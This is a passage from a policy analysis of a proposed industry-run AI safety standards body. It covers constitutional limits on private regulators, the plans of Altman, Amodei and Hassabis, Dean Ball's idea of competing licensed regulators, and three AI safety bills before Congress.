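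Hassabis's proposal would give open-source representatives seats on the board and exempt models below the threshold. The reported plan settles neither of these protections. ANSI's one-third limit on any single interest would be a stronger protection, and a body with three founding developers could meet it only by bringing in many outsiders.

Hassabis also suggested that the body might coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew. Without government approval, three rivals that agreed to delay products could face antitrust suits, whatever their motive.

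### Constitutional limits

Frazier calls the argument for delegating power to private experts serious but incomplete, because past schemes ran into "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers". The best-known barrier is the doctrine that Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency stays in charge.

Recent cases suggest how much control a federal agency must keep over a private regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private regulator, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the rules the authority wrote. Congress gave the commission that power about six weeks later. In 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

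A purely voluntary body avoids the constitutional problem because it uses no government power. The problem arises at Hassabis's second stage, when passing the tests becomes a condition of release. An agency would then need the power to overrule the body's standards and review its decisions, and Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law. The agency would also need enough AI expertise to do this properly, which the SEC does not have. So the government would still need the expertise that supporters hope to borrow from industry, though on a smaller scale.

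### Altman, Amodei and competing regulators

According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They differed on how much power the US federal government should have.

OpenAI's framework would have federal law override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the framework specified this preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the scheme depended on. If Congress adopted preemption and the rest came slowly, California's SB 53 would be overridden before anything replaced it. The Standards Authority cannot itself override state law, but a working industry body would make preemption easier to defend in Congress.

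Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. This would be the most binding of the three plans. But the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A federal agency that lacks staff can end up depending on the companies almost as much as an industry body does.

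Anthropic has nonetheless joined the private plan. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already talking before Amodei's public call in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. He may see the private body as a first step toward regulation or as the best available substitute for it. Whether Anthropic supports the stronger bills in Congress would be better evidence of his view than his essays.

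The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed in 2025 to have several private regulators instead of one. Government would license them, and developers could choose which to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers did with its models. Competition should keep the regulators efficient, and would stop three companies from controlling the only regulator. But developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient, as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Ball replies that government could withdraw a bad regulator's licence, which would also end its clients' legal protection. That would work only if officials could tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one, and were willing to strip a major developer of its protection.

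### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, none of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Who tests | Distinctive feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Builds a federal regulator around outside verification | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
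| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Depends on a supply of capable verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developers are liable for unintended harm their models do to others; government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start 18 months after it becomes law |

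Any of the three would give the government a power over releases that the Standards Authority lacks. The SAFE AI Act, the only one that would clearly reach the top step of the scale, had only one Republican backer, and Duball wrote after the September accord that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The companies therefore probably don't expect the act to pass soon. In the bargaining models, firms that don't expect a law soon offer little.

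The two other bills could draw on the Standards Authority's work, because somebody would have to decide which verifiers qualify and what they should check. If the Commerce Department could rewrite the authority's standards and reject its auditors, having the industry begin the work might save the government a year or two. If Congress recognised every auditor the authority had approved, the companies would have chosen their own examiners before the law was written.
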